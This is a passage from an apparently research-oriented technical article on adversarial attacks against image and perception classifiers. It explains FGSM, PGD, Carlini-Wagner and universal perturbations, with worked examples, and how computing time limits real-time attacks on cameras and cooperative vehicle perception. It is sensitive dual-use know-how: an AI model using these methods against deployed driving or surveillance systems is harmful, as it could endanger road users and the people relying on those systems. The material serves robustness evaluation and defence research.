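# Real-time adversarial attacks: the run-time cost of computing perturbations and the use of precomputed starting points

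## Adversarial perturbations and how they are computed

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, sometimes too faint for a person to see, that makes a machine-learning model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. Researchers had noted a cruder version by 2004, when spammers could get past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that neural networks for images were also vulnerable, and the standard attack methods were developed over the next four years. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker modifies the inputs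 that a deployed model receives.

In a real-time attack, the perturbation must be ready before a deadline, such as the moment the next camera frame reaches the model. Even a perfect perturbation has no effect if it is late. What an attacker can achieve therefore depends on how long a perturbation takes to compute, which follows from how the standard methods work.

### A classifier, its loss and the gradient

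A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel intensities of an image scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns a label. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $Z(x)$ into positive numbers that sum to 1, which serve as probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. The logits also depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, which are learned during training.

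The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303. Training fixes the inputs and changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attack fixes $\theta$ and changes $x$ to raise it.

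The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to know which direction to change the input. Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as one input value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind most network training, computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to compute the loss, and the backward pass carries derivatives from the loss back to the input. One such pair of passes gives the entries for all input values, of which a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528. The pair is the natural unit for measuring the computation required by the attacks that follow.

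### Budget, goal and access

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$ under a stated norm, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the size of its largest single change, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ can alter every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such distance measures human perception perfectly, and decline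 to say which is best. Papers also use different scales for pixel values. A budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is equivalent to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

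Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to submit queries and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Papers on gradient attacks usually use "white-box" more narrowly, to mean access to the model's parameters and gradients. An attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on their own model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target model.

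Perturbations are less effective when they are computed on one network and transferred to another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Their network, which had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images), classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A seven-step attack using the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained only on clean images.

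### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack moves each input value by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This takes one forward and one backward pass. A targeted attack computes the loss for the target label $t$ and subtracts the step to reduce that loss. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also covers an L2 version, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign.

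The argument for using the sign comes from linear models. If the output is $w^\top x$, a perturbation changes it by $w^\top \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget, this change is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the sign of $w_i$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, so for a fixed budget per pixel, the shift grows with the number of pixels. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, a linear score on the 150,528-value image above would move by almost 12.

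Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them. In their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a maxout network (a popular type at the time) misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

### Several steps: projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient after each:

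$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed region. Under an L-infinity budget, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. The search can start at $x$ or, as Mądry and colleagues prefer, at a random point within the budget. A run of $k$ steps requires $k$ forward and $k$ backward passes, which must run one after another because each gradient depends on the previous step.

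### A worked example

For example, a classifier with three inputs and two classes, A and B, might compute the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$ and give class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ belongs to class A, and its score is $1.8 - 0.8 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$. The classifier therefore gives class A a probability of 0.690 and classifies the input correctly. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s}) = 0.371$.

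The gradient of this loss is $-(1-p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probability of A and $w = (3, -2, 1)$ is the weight vector. Here it equals $-0.310 \times (3, -2, 1) = (-0.930, 0.620, -0.310)$, and its signs are $(-1, +1, -1)$.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, FGSM moves each input by 0.2 in the direction of those signs, to $(0.4, 0.6, 0.1)$. The score drops by $0.2 \times (3+2+1) = 1.2$ to $-0.4$, the classifier now outputs B, and the loss is 0.913.

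PGD with a step size of 0.12 first reaches $(0.48, 0.52, 0.18)$. The score there is 0.08, barely on A's side of the boundary, and the loss has risen to 0.654. The new gradient is $-0.480 \times (3, -2, 1)$, which is larger than before but has the same signs. A second step would give $(0.36, 0.64, 0.06)$, which differs from the original by 0.24 in every input, so the projection reduces each difference to 0.2.

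| Point | Inputs | Score | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.80 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| After FGSM | (0.40, 0.60, 0.10) | −0.40 | 0.401 | 0.913 |
| After PGD step 1 | (0.48, 0.52, 0.18) | 0.08 | 0.520 | 0.654 |
| After PGD step 2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.10) | −0.40 | 0.401 | 0.913 |

PGD produces the same perturbation as FGSM but takes twice the computation. It cannot improve on FGSM for logistic regression because FGSM already finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so recomputing them does not change the direction of the perturbation.

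### What the extra steps buy on a real network

In a deep network, the signs of the gradient do change along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction, which goes against the linear account. FGSM still works in practice, but a method that recomputes the gradient along the way could improve on it.

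How much extra gradient steps help depends on the attack's goal. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, a single FGSM step cut accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%. Seven PGD steps cut it to 50.0% and twenty to 45.8%, so one gradient caused three quarters of the accuracy loss that twenty did. Their MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Using 2,000 gradients per image instead of one therefore lowered accuracy by only about six more points. They also found that the loss levels off after a small number of steps. These results are for untargeted attacks on defended models; FGSM alone cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

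A single gradient, however, is rarely enough for a targeted attack on a large model, where the attacker needs one specific error. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, with randomly chosen target classes. FGSM produced the target class on 2% of images, even though they searched for an $\varepsilon$ that worked. An iterative version close to PGD produced it on 99%.

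### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss as far as they can. Chan (2020), in lecture slides on the subject, calls this a maximum-loss attack and sets beside it the regularised attack, which puts the size of the perturbation into the objective and lets the optimiser trade it against success. The Carlini-Wagner attack is of the regularised sort. Its L2 version searches for a variable $w$ (unrelated to the weights above) that minimises

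$$\big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big),$$

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The expression $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ is the perturbed image. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The function $f$ is the largest of the other logits minus the target's logit, with a floor of $-\kappa$, so it is zero or below once the target's logit is the largest. The constant $\kappa$ sets the margin the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, the library *Torchattacks* (2020) replaces $f$ with the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others, with the same floor.

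Much of the computation goes into finding the constant $c$. In the three-input example, with B as the target, $\kappa = 0$ and the score $s$ as the difference between the two logits, $c = 0.1$ is too small because the optimum leaves the score at 0.1 and the label at A. Any $c$ above about 0.114 brings the input to the boundary between the classes, with the perturbation $(-0.171, 0.114, -0.057)$ and an L2 size of 0.214. The smallest sign step that reaches the boundary has an L2 size of 0.231. For a real network nobody knows the right $c$ beforehand, so the attack has to search for it and solve the whole problem again at each trial value.

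When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the objective, they used 20 trial values with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser at each, or 200,000 gradient steps per image. Many of these steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. They report that their attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the same norms. Running hundreds of attacks in parallel on a graphics processor raised performance by a factor of 10 to 100, which greatly speeds up work on a test set but does little for a single frame that is needed immediately. Their L-infinity version solves a series of slightly different problems, and starting each search from the previous solution, known as a warm start, made it about as fast as the L2 version.

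With that much computation, the attack finds very small perturbations. It reached the chosen target on every image tested, even against networks protected by defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Researchers still use the attack as a benchmark, and *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) adapts it to a newer type of network layer.

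### An attacker with all the time in the world

None of these methods sets a time limit for computing a perturbation. FGSM is fast, but Goodfellow and colleagues valued its speed mainly because it made adversarial training practical. Mądry and colleagues considered limiting the attacker's computing power, as cryptographers do, but chose to limit the attacker to gradient information instead, with no cap on the number of steps. Carlini and Wagner judged that run time would not stop a real attacker, because no attack took more than a few minutes per input. That is a fair answer for a stored photograph, but a camera that records 25 frames a second produces 1,500 frames in one minute.

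*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) states that researchers treat execution time as secondary because they assume the attacker prepares the perturbation offline, before the input appears. This is possible with a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant for most inputs. A perturbation fitted to a particular input can't be computed until at least part of that input exists, so it must be computed online, and the computing time counts against the deadline. *ROOM* lists surveillance cameras, voice assistants and intelligent transport systems among the systems that act on data as they arrive. It also names stock-market data as such a stream, which extends the list to automated trading. Cooperative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data or features to detect objects they cannot see themselves, is also time-sensitive because a shared view of the road soon goes out of date.

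## How much computing a deadline allows

A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds (ms) between frames, but the attacker can do some of the computing before a given frame exists. Guesmi and colleagues distinguish offline computing time, before the attacker acquires the input under attack, from online computing time, after the attacker acquires it.

Most published attacks do either all of their computing online or none of it. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack do all of it online and assume no limit on it, which Guesmi and colleagues write as $(T_{off} = 0,\ T_{on} = \infty)$. A universal perturbation needs no online computing, so it corresponds to $(T_{off} = \infty,\ T_{on} = 0)$. Generators and hybrid attacks lie in between. A generator trains offline and runs one forward pass online, and a hybrid attack starts its online search from a pattern found offline.

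Moving work offline can save a great deal of time during an attack. At an assumed 8 ms per gradient step, the 200,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner allowed for each image would take about 27 minutes. An attacker who started when the frame arrived would finish some 48,000 frames later, a delay that running the steps beforehand avoids. Even a universal perturbation takes a little online time, because the attacker still has to add the pattern to the input and get it to the victim model.

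### From capture to result

Four steps take place between the capture of an input and the victim's response to it: the attacker acquires the input, computes the perturbation and delivers it, and the victim processes what it receives. If a frame takes 5 ms to reach the attacker, a faster processor can't recover that time.

The deadline for an attack can be the moment when the victim's model reads its input or the moment when the victim's result is due. Only in the second case does the victim's processing use up part of the time before the deadline. Research on cooperative perception has used both conventions. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the attacker less than 50 ms, because vehicles exchange data 10 to 20 times a second and the false data must go out before the receiving vehicle fuses it with its own data. *From Per-Frame Search to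 Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 ms, which includes the receiving vehicle's fusion and object detection.

These attackers must meet a deadline to change the victim's answer. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the attacker fills a camera image with phantom objects so that the victim's tracking software misses its own deadline.

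### The number of steps that fit

Let $D$ be the time between capture and deadline, $c$ the time per search step, and $o$ the fixed overhead, meaning everything that takes equally long however many steps the attacker runs. A search of $k$ steps is on time if $o + kc \le D$, so the largest number of steps that fits is

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{D - o}{c} \right\rfloor .$$

The brackets round down, because a half-finished step produces no gradient and therefore no improvement. If the overhead alone exceeds $D$, no step fits.

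In a hypothetical example, the deadline is 33 ms and overhead takes 9 ms, which leaves the attacker 24 ms for searching. If each step takes 8 ms, the attacker completes three. With a larger victim model, a step might take 20 ms, and the attacker would complete only one, since the remaining 4 ms is too short to compute another gradient. At 25 ms per step, the attacker can't complete any.

The three-step case uses all the available time, so if each step took 8.1 ms, only two would fit. Faster steps help more here than lower overhead. Halving the time per step to 4 ms doubles the number of steps to six, while removing the overhead entirely allows only four. Extra processors can run searches from several random starting points in parallel, but because PGD steps run in sequence, they can't shorten a search unless they speed up the individual step.

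How much damage $k$ steps do depends on the network and the attack. Limiting the attacker to a single step would have made little difference against the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, but it would have almost completely stopped Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on Inception v3.

The PGD version published by Guesmi and colleagues checks the clock before each step and stops once the time budget has passed. With a budget of 24 ms and steps of 10 ms, it would start a third step at 20 ms and finish at 30 ms, 6 ms late. The formula rounds down and allows only two steps. To avoid ever being late, a program has to stop as soon as the remaining time is shorter than one step. The clock in the published version also starts when the search starts, so the budget covers computing but not acquisition or delivery.

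### Latency, throughput and slow inputs

A deadline limits latency, the time from the arrival of an input to the delivery of its perturbation. High throughput, the number of perturbations finished per second, does not guarantee that an attack meets the deadline. Suppose a graphics processor perturbs 64 images together in 320 ms. Its throughput is 200 images a second, or 5 ms per image, but no perturbation is ready until 320 ms after the batch begins. On a live camera at 30 frames a second, the attacker would also have to wait more than two seconds to collect 64 frames.

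Guesmi and colleagues restate their time budgets as frame rates, so 0.04 seconds becomes 25 frames a second. That fairly describes how fast the search can run when it handles one image at a time. But frames arrive 40 ms apart at that rate, and a search that uses the full 40 ms leaves no time to acquire the frame or deliver the result. The attacker could keep up with the camera by overlapping these tasks, for instance by fetching one frame while perturbing another, but each perturbation would still be ready too late for its own frame.

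Average times can also be misleading. Suppose one attack takes 20 ms on nine inputs out of ten and 150 ms on the tenth, while another always takes 34 ms. Their mean times are almost the same, at 33 and 34 ms, but with a deadline of 33 ms the first attack finishes on time for 90% of inputs and the second for none.

Engineers who build real-time systems plan for the worst case because a single missed deadline can be dangerous. An attacker can often succeed even if some frames are late, so the worst-case time matters less to them than the share of inputs they perturb in time. Late frames matter more when an attack needs several frames in a row. For example, Zhang and colleagues' attack shifts the apparent position of a car over three frames. If each perturbation had an independent 90% chance of being on time, all three would be on time in 73% of attempts.

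The quantity of interest is success within the deadline. For $N$ inputs, where perturbation $i$ arrives after time $t_i$, it is

$$S(D) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{perturbation } i \text{ works and } t_i \le D\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. It does not follow from separate figures for success and speed. If 90% of perturbations work and 80% are on time, the share that do both can be anything from 70% to 80%. It will tend towards the lower end if the inputs that take longest are ones on which the attack would eventually have succeeded.

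Papers on black-box attacks often report the number of queries to the victim model instead of the time taken. A thousand queries take one second if each takes 1 ms, but 50 seconds over a connection that needs 50 ms for each reply. Zhang and colleagues measured both queries and time for the part of their attack that plans the car's false path. With access to the gradients of the software that predicts how vehicles will move, planning took 5 ms per frame. Without gradients, the attacker nudged each planning variable up and down and observed the change, which required 12 queries and took 20 ms. Queries can also run in parallel, so a higher count does not always mean a longer wait.

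### Run times measured in 2026

The online times reported in 2026 differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. One of the slower attacks, Adversarial Flow Matching, uses a generative model to alter driving images in ways that are hard to see. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.7 seconds per sample on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. That is about 200 frames at 30 frames a second.

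The method is called one-step generation because its generative model produces an image in a single network evaluation, instead of the many that diffusion models need. The attack repeats that evaluation for 50 rounds of gradient updates. If those rounds account for nearly all of the 6.7 seconds, each takes about 0.13 seconds, or four camera frames, so even one round would miss a 33 ms deadline.

Zeng and colleagues accept that this rules out attacking every frame at 30 Hz, and propose perturbing occasional frames at critical moments. In their driving simulations, they attacked one frame in ten. At 30 Hz, that would require a new perturbation every third of a second, but the attack takes 20 times that long to compute one. Even if it targeted fewer frames, each perturbation would be ready only 200 frames after the one it was fitted to. A driving simulator can pause while the attack computes,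 so the damage they found in simulation is not evidence that the attack could run fast enough on a road.

Zhang and colleagues come much closer to a realistic deadline. Their attack makes a shared map of the road show a real car slightly out of place. It simulates what a laser scanner would record if the car stood at the false position, then corrects the result with a small neural network trained offline. The whole computation took about 36 ms on a server with an Nvidia L40S graphics processor. A single PGD step took 70 ms, so not even one fits within their 50 ms limit. On simulated traffic, their attack also succeeded far more often, moving the detected car close to the chosen position in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the victim model, compared with 9% to 15% for PGD.

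The 36 ms computation leaves 14 ms before the 50 ms limit, but that margin depends on parallel planning and a fast server. Simulating the scan took 20 ms, encoding it 5 ms and running the neural network less than 1 ms, so about 10 ms are unaccounted for. Planning the false path takes another 5 ms with gradients or 20 ms without. Zhang and colleagues run the planning in parallel with the rest. If the two ran one after the other, the version without gradients would need 56 ms and miss the limit. On a computer 1.4 times slower, the 36 ms computation alone would use up the full 50 ms.

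In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested attacks on software that works out an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. They gave each attack 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 seconds per image. The attacker could tilt the image by up to 10 degrees and change its contrast, so the search covered two numbers instead of thousands of pixels. An error above 1,000 metres counted as a failure. On unaltered images, the software's median error was already 200 to 240 metres, depending on the method used to calculate the position.

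A gradient attack raised the median error to about 500 metres, where it levelled off. GeoRobust, a global search that divides the range of possible tilts and contrasts into smaller and smaller regions, passed the 1,000-metre threshold within 2 seconds, so at least half of the images had failed by then. Theau and Ducoffe call 2 seconds a real-time budget, but that is generous, since a camera at 30 frames a second records 60 frames in that time. They do not name the hardware, so readers cannot tell how many candidates the search tried or how much sooner a faster machine would have finished.

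The step formula gives the number of steps that fit within the deadline, but extra steps help only if the search is still making progress. In their tests, more time did little for the gradient attack because it had settled on a tilt and contrast where no small change increased the error. When the tests varied the permitted tilt instead of the time, the attack did no better than trying tilts at random, and it did worse than random once contrast could also vary.

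| Attack | Hardware | Online computing time | Limit considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Flow Matching (Zeng and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 6.7 s on average | 33 ms |
| Shifting a car's position (Zhang and colleagues) | L40S server | about 36 ms | 50 ms |
| One PGD step (Zhang and colleagues) | L40S server | 70 ms | 50 ms |
| GeoRobust (Theau and Ducoffe) | not named | up to 2 s to pass the failure threshold | 0.1 to 5 s |
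| One PGD step, five victim systems (Wang and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Thor | 6.1 to 81.3 ms | 100 ms |

A single PGD step took 70 ms on a server and as little as 6.1 ms on the Jetson AGX Thor, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots. These times can't be used as a ranking because the victim models differed and the measurements covered different work. Wang and colleagues started from stored features, the intermediate data that vehicles share, so their times exclude converting raw sensor readings into features.

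Reported times can also be inconsistent within a single study. Zeng and colleagues report that, against the same victim model, FGSM took 0.14 seconds per image on ordinary traffic scenes and 6.13 seconds on complex ones. The larger figure is probably an error, because FGSM computes one gradient in either case and they give a range of 0.1 to 1.8 seconds for FGSM and PGD in the text. Start-up overhead can inflate a measurement in this way, so Wang and colleagues discard the first two frames.

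### Crafting time is not the whole delay

An attack can miss its deadline even when its crafting time, the time spent computing the perturbation, is within the limit. Wang and colleagues timed PGD attacks on five systems that let vehicles with different sensors share features. On one of them, UniTrans, a single step took 81.3 ms, and the receiving vehicle then needed another 41.9 ms to fuse the altered features with its own and detect objects. The total of 123.2 ms exceeds the 100 ms limit, even without the time needed to convert sensor readings into features.

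The difference determines whether the attack works at all. With the larger of the two perturbation budgets tested, that single step lowered the average precision of UniTrans from 0.882 to 0.038. In a table of crafting times, this would look like a highly effective real-time attack, but it would fail a test that counted late results as failures.

Their measurements can also be used to check the step formula on real hardware. They timed searches of 1, 5, 50 and 400 steps. A straight line through the 1-step and 400-step times predicts the other two to within 3% on all five systems, so a fixed overhead plus a constant time per step describes the search time well. The table below shows how many steps fit into 100 ms according to that line, with and without the receiving vehicle's processing.

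| Victim system | Search overhead (ms) | Cost per step (ms) | Fusion and detection (ms) | Steps that fit, crafting only | Steps that fit, with fusion and detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 22 | 21 |
| STAMP | 2.1 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 18 | 18 |
| CodeFilling | 6.4 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 7 | 6 |
| GenComm | 15.6 | 25.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 2 |
| UniTrans | 24.0 | 57.3 | 41.9 | 1 | 0 |

The extra processing hardly matters on the two fastest systems. It matters most where the victim is slow, because a large model slows both the attacker's search and the victim's own processing. All of these counts are somewhat too high because they leave out sensor processing and radio transmission and use median times, which half of all frames exceed.

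The 100 ms limit comes from an exchange rate of ten messages a second. The attacker and the receiving vehicle use separate computers, so the attacker could prepare one message while the victim processes the previous one. The attacker needs 81.3 ms and the victim 41.9 ms, so both could keep up with ten messages a second, although every result would appear 123 ms after capture. Whether the UniTrans attack fails therefore depends on whether the receiving vehicle rejects older data. An attack can still work with slightly outdated information. On HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, a 50-step search that had to rely on the victim's previous message left average precision only 0.03 to 0.11 higher than a search with current data.

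### What a fair timed test reports

An attack's success rate at one time limit is weak evidence of its success rate at another. A fair test measures success at several limits, as Theau and Ducoffe do, because the ranking of attacks can change with the time allowed. On UniTrans, a 500-step search did more damage than a generator that needs 2 ms, but the search took 28.6 seconds per frame. Comparing only the final damage would favor the search, even though it is too slow for real-time use.

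Timing should run from the capture of the input until the perturbation has taken effect, and the report should list the parts of that interval. Late perturbations count as failures. A mean over successful attempts alone is especially misleading because it leaves out the inputs on which the search ran out of time. Percentiles are more informative. Gu and colleagues report the 99th percentile, the time that one frame in a hundred exceeds, along with the share of frames that miss a 33 ms limit. Processing can slow down without missing any deadlines, as in one of their tests, where an attack made the victim's processing 1.47 times slower.

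Each reported time should come with the hardware, the numerical precision, the number of inputs processed together and the method of measurement. A graphics processor runs commands separately from the program that issues them, so a program that reads the clock too early records only how long it took to issue the commands. Wang and colleagues wait for the processor to finish before they read the clock. Gu and colleagues do the same, and also fix the processor's speed and run 20 warm-up rounds. The test machine should resemble the attacker's likely equipment, since a result from a server may not hold for a computer in a car.

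The comparison should also include a universal perturbation, which requires no online computing. If an online attack cannot do better than the universal perturbation within the deadline, its online computing has no benefit. It would also be reasonable to let the attacker send the universal perturbation whenever the search does not finish in time, and to count that attempt as a success if it works.

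An attack that starts from a precomputed pattern has to be compared with one that starts from random noise and has the same amount of time. A start from zero is too weak a baseline. When Guesmi and colleagues ran ten PGD steps against a network that classifies handwritten digits, its accuracy was 84.9% if the search began at zero and 47% if it began at a random point. Without a random start in the comparison, an improvement that noise alone can produce would be attributed to the precomputed pattern.

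## Universal perturbations: one pattern computed in advance

An attacker who can't predict the next input can still prepare for it if one pattern works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for image classifiers. Write $k(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and $\mu$ for the distribution of inputs it receives, such as natural photographs. A single perturbation $\delta$ is universal at rate $r$ if

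$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big[k(x+\delta) \neq k(x)\big] \ge r.$$

The probability on the right is the fooling rate, which counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Suppose a model is right on 70% of clean images and a pattern fools it on 80%. Accuracy could then be as high as 50%, in the unlikely case that the pattern corrected every earlier mistake. The rate also holds only for the distribution $\mu$, so a pattern made for photographs may have little effect on X-rays.

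### Building the pattern image by image

The 2016 algorithm starts with $\delta = 0$ and works through a set of training images. If the current pattern changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra perturbation, in L2 norm, that moves the perturbed image across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. It adds this correction to $\delta$ and projects the sum back into the budget if necessary. It repeats its passes over the training images until the fooling rate on them reaches the target.

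Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found each correction with an earlier method, DeepFool. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves the point to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

The three-input classifier from the first section, with score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$, shows why one pass may not be enough. Two inputs of class A have scores of 0.8 and 1.1, and the L-infinity budget is 0.2. The correction for the first input is $(-0.171, 0.114, -0.057)$, which lowers every score by 0.8. The second input still has a score of 0.3, so the algorithm adds $(-0.064, 0.043, -0.021)$. The first entry of the sum is now $-0.236$, which exceeds the budget. After projection, the pattern is $(-0.2, 0.157, -0.079)$ and the second input has a score of 0.107, still in class A. Two more passes lower that score to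 0.044. If each correction stopped exactly at the boundary, the second input would never cross it, so each correction has to overshoot slightly.

Patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. These rates were within two percentage points of those on the training images. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

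### Maximising the average loss

In the example, the algorithm makes poor use of its budget. Moving every value by the full 0.2, to $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$, lowers all scores by 1.2 and fools the classifier on both inputs at once. Later methods look for such a pattern directly, by maximising the average loss over $n$ training images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, \hat{y}_i),$$

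where $\hat{y}_i$ is the label that the model gives to the clean image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, trace this form to work by Ali Shafahi and colleagues in 2020 and describe it as common practice since.

The procedure is PGD on a batch of images instead of a single input. The attacker adds the current $\delta$ to every image in the batch, averages the gradients of the loss, moves $\delta$ a small step in the direction of the average gradient's signs, and clips it to the budget. Averaging preserves the directions that raise the loss on many images, while directions that raise it on some images and lower it on others tend to cancel out. In the example, both inputs have gradient signs $(-1, +1, -1)$, so one full step gives the better pattern.

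Twenty passes over 10,000 images in batches of 125 take 1,600 updates and require 200,000 gradients, as many as Carlini and Wagner allowed for a single image.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that perturbations made with this plain form of average-loss training fooled five networks on an average of 91.7% of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported an average of 82.5% for their algorithm on nearly the same networks, but it reached only 69.4% when Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran it.

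### Why one pattern works on many inputs

A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, so the direction that lowers the score fastest is the same for every input. A deep network has a curved boundary, and the shortest way across it could in principle point in an unrelated direction for each image. If so, a universal pattern would be little better than random noise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, to test whether the decision boundaries near different images share directions. For many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label, which is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it reaches the boundary. They scaled these perturbations to equal length, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which show how much of the variation each direction accounts for. The singular values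 decreased much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors, so the boundaries share a fairly small set of directions.

To check that these shared directions matter, they drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 strongest. At an L2 size of 2,000, it fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to find those directions. A wholly random vector of the same size fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation on 85%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the training algorithm choosing a good direction within the shared space instead of a random one.

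A single pattern also can't make a two-class linear classifier mislabel inputs from both classes, because a pattern that pushes inputs out of class A pushes inputs of class B further into B. Networks with a thousand classes are less restrictive, since one pattern can push inputs from many classes into the same wrong class. On GoogLeNet, the pattern sent most images towards a few dominant labels, although the algorithm didn't target any label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

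Further training did not remove the shared directions. Training the VGG-F network on images containing universal perturbations lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed pattern from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the process brought no further improvement. The attacker had to compute a new pattern for the changed network, but could again do this offline.

### What a shared pattern gives up

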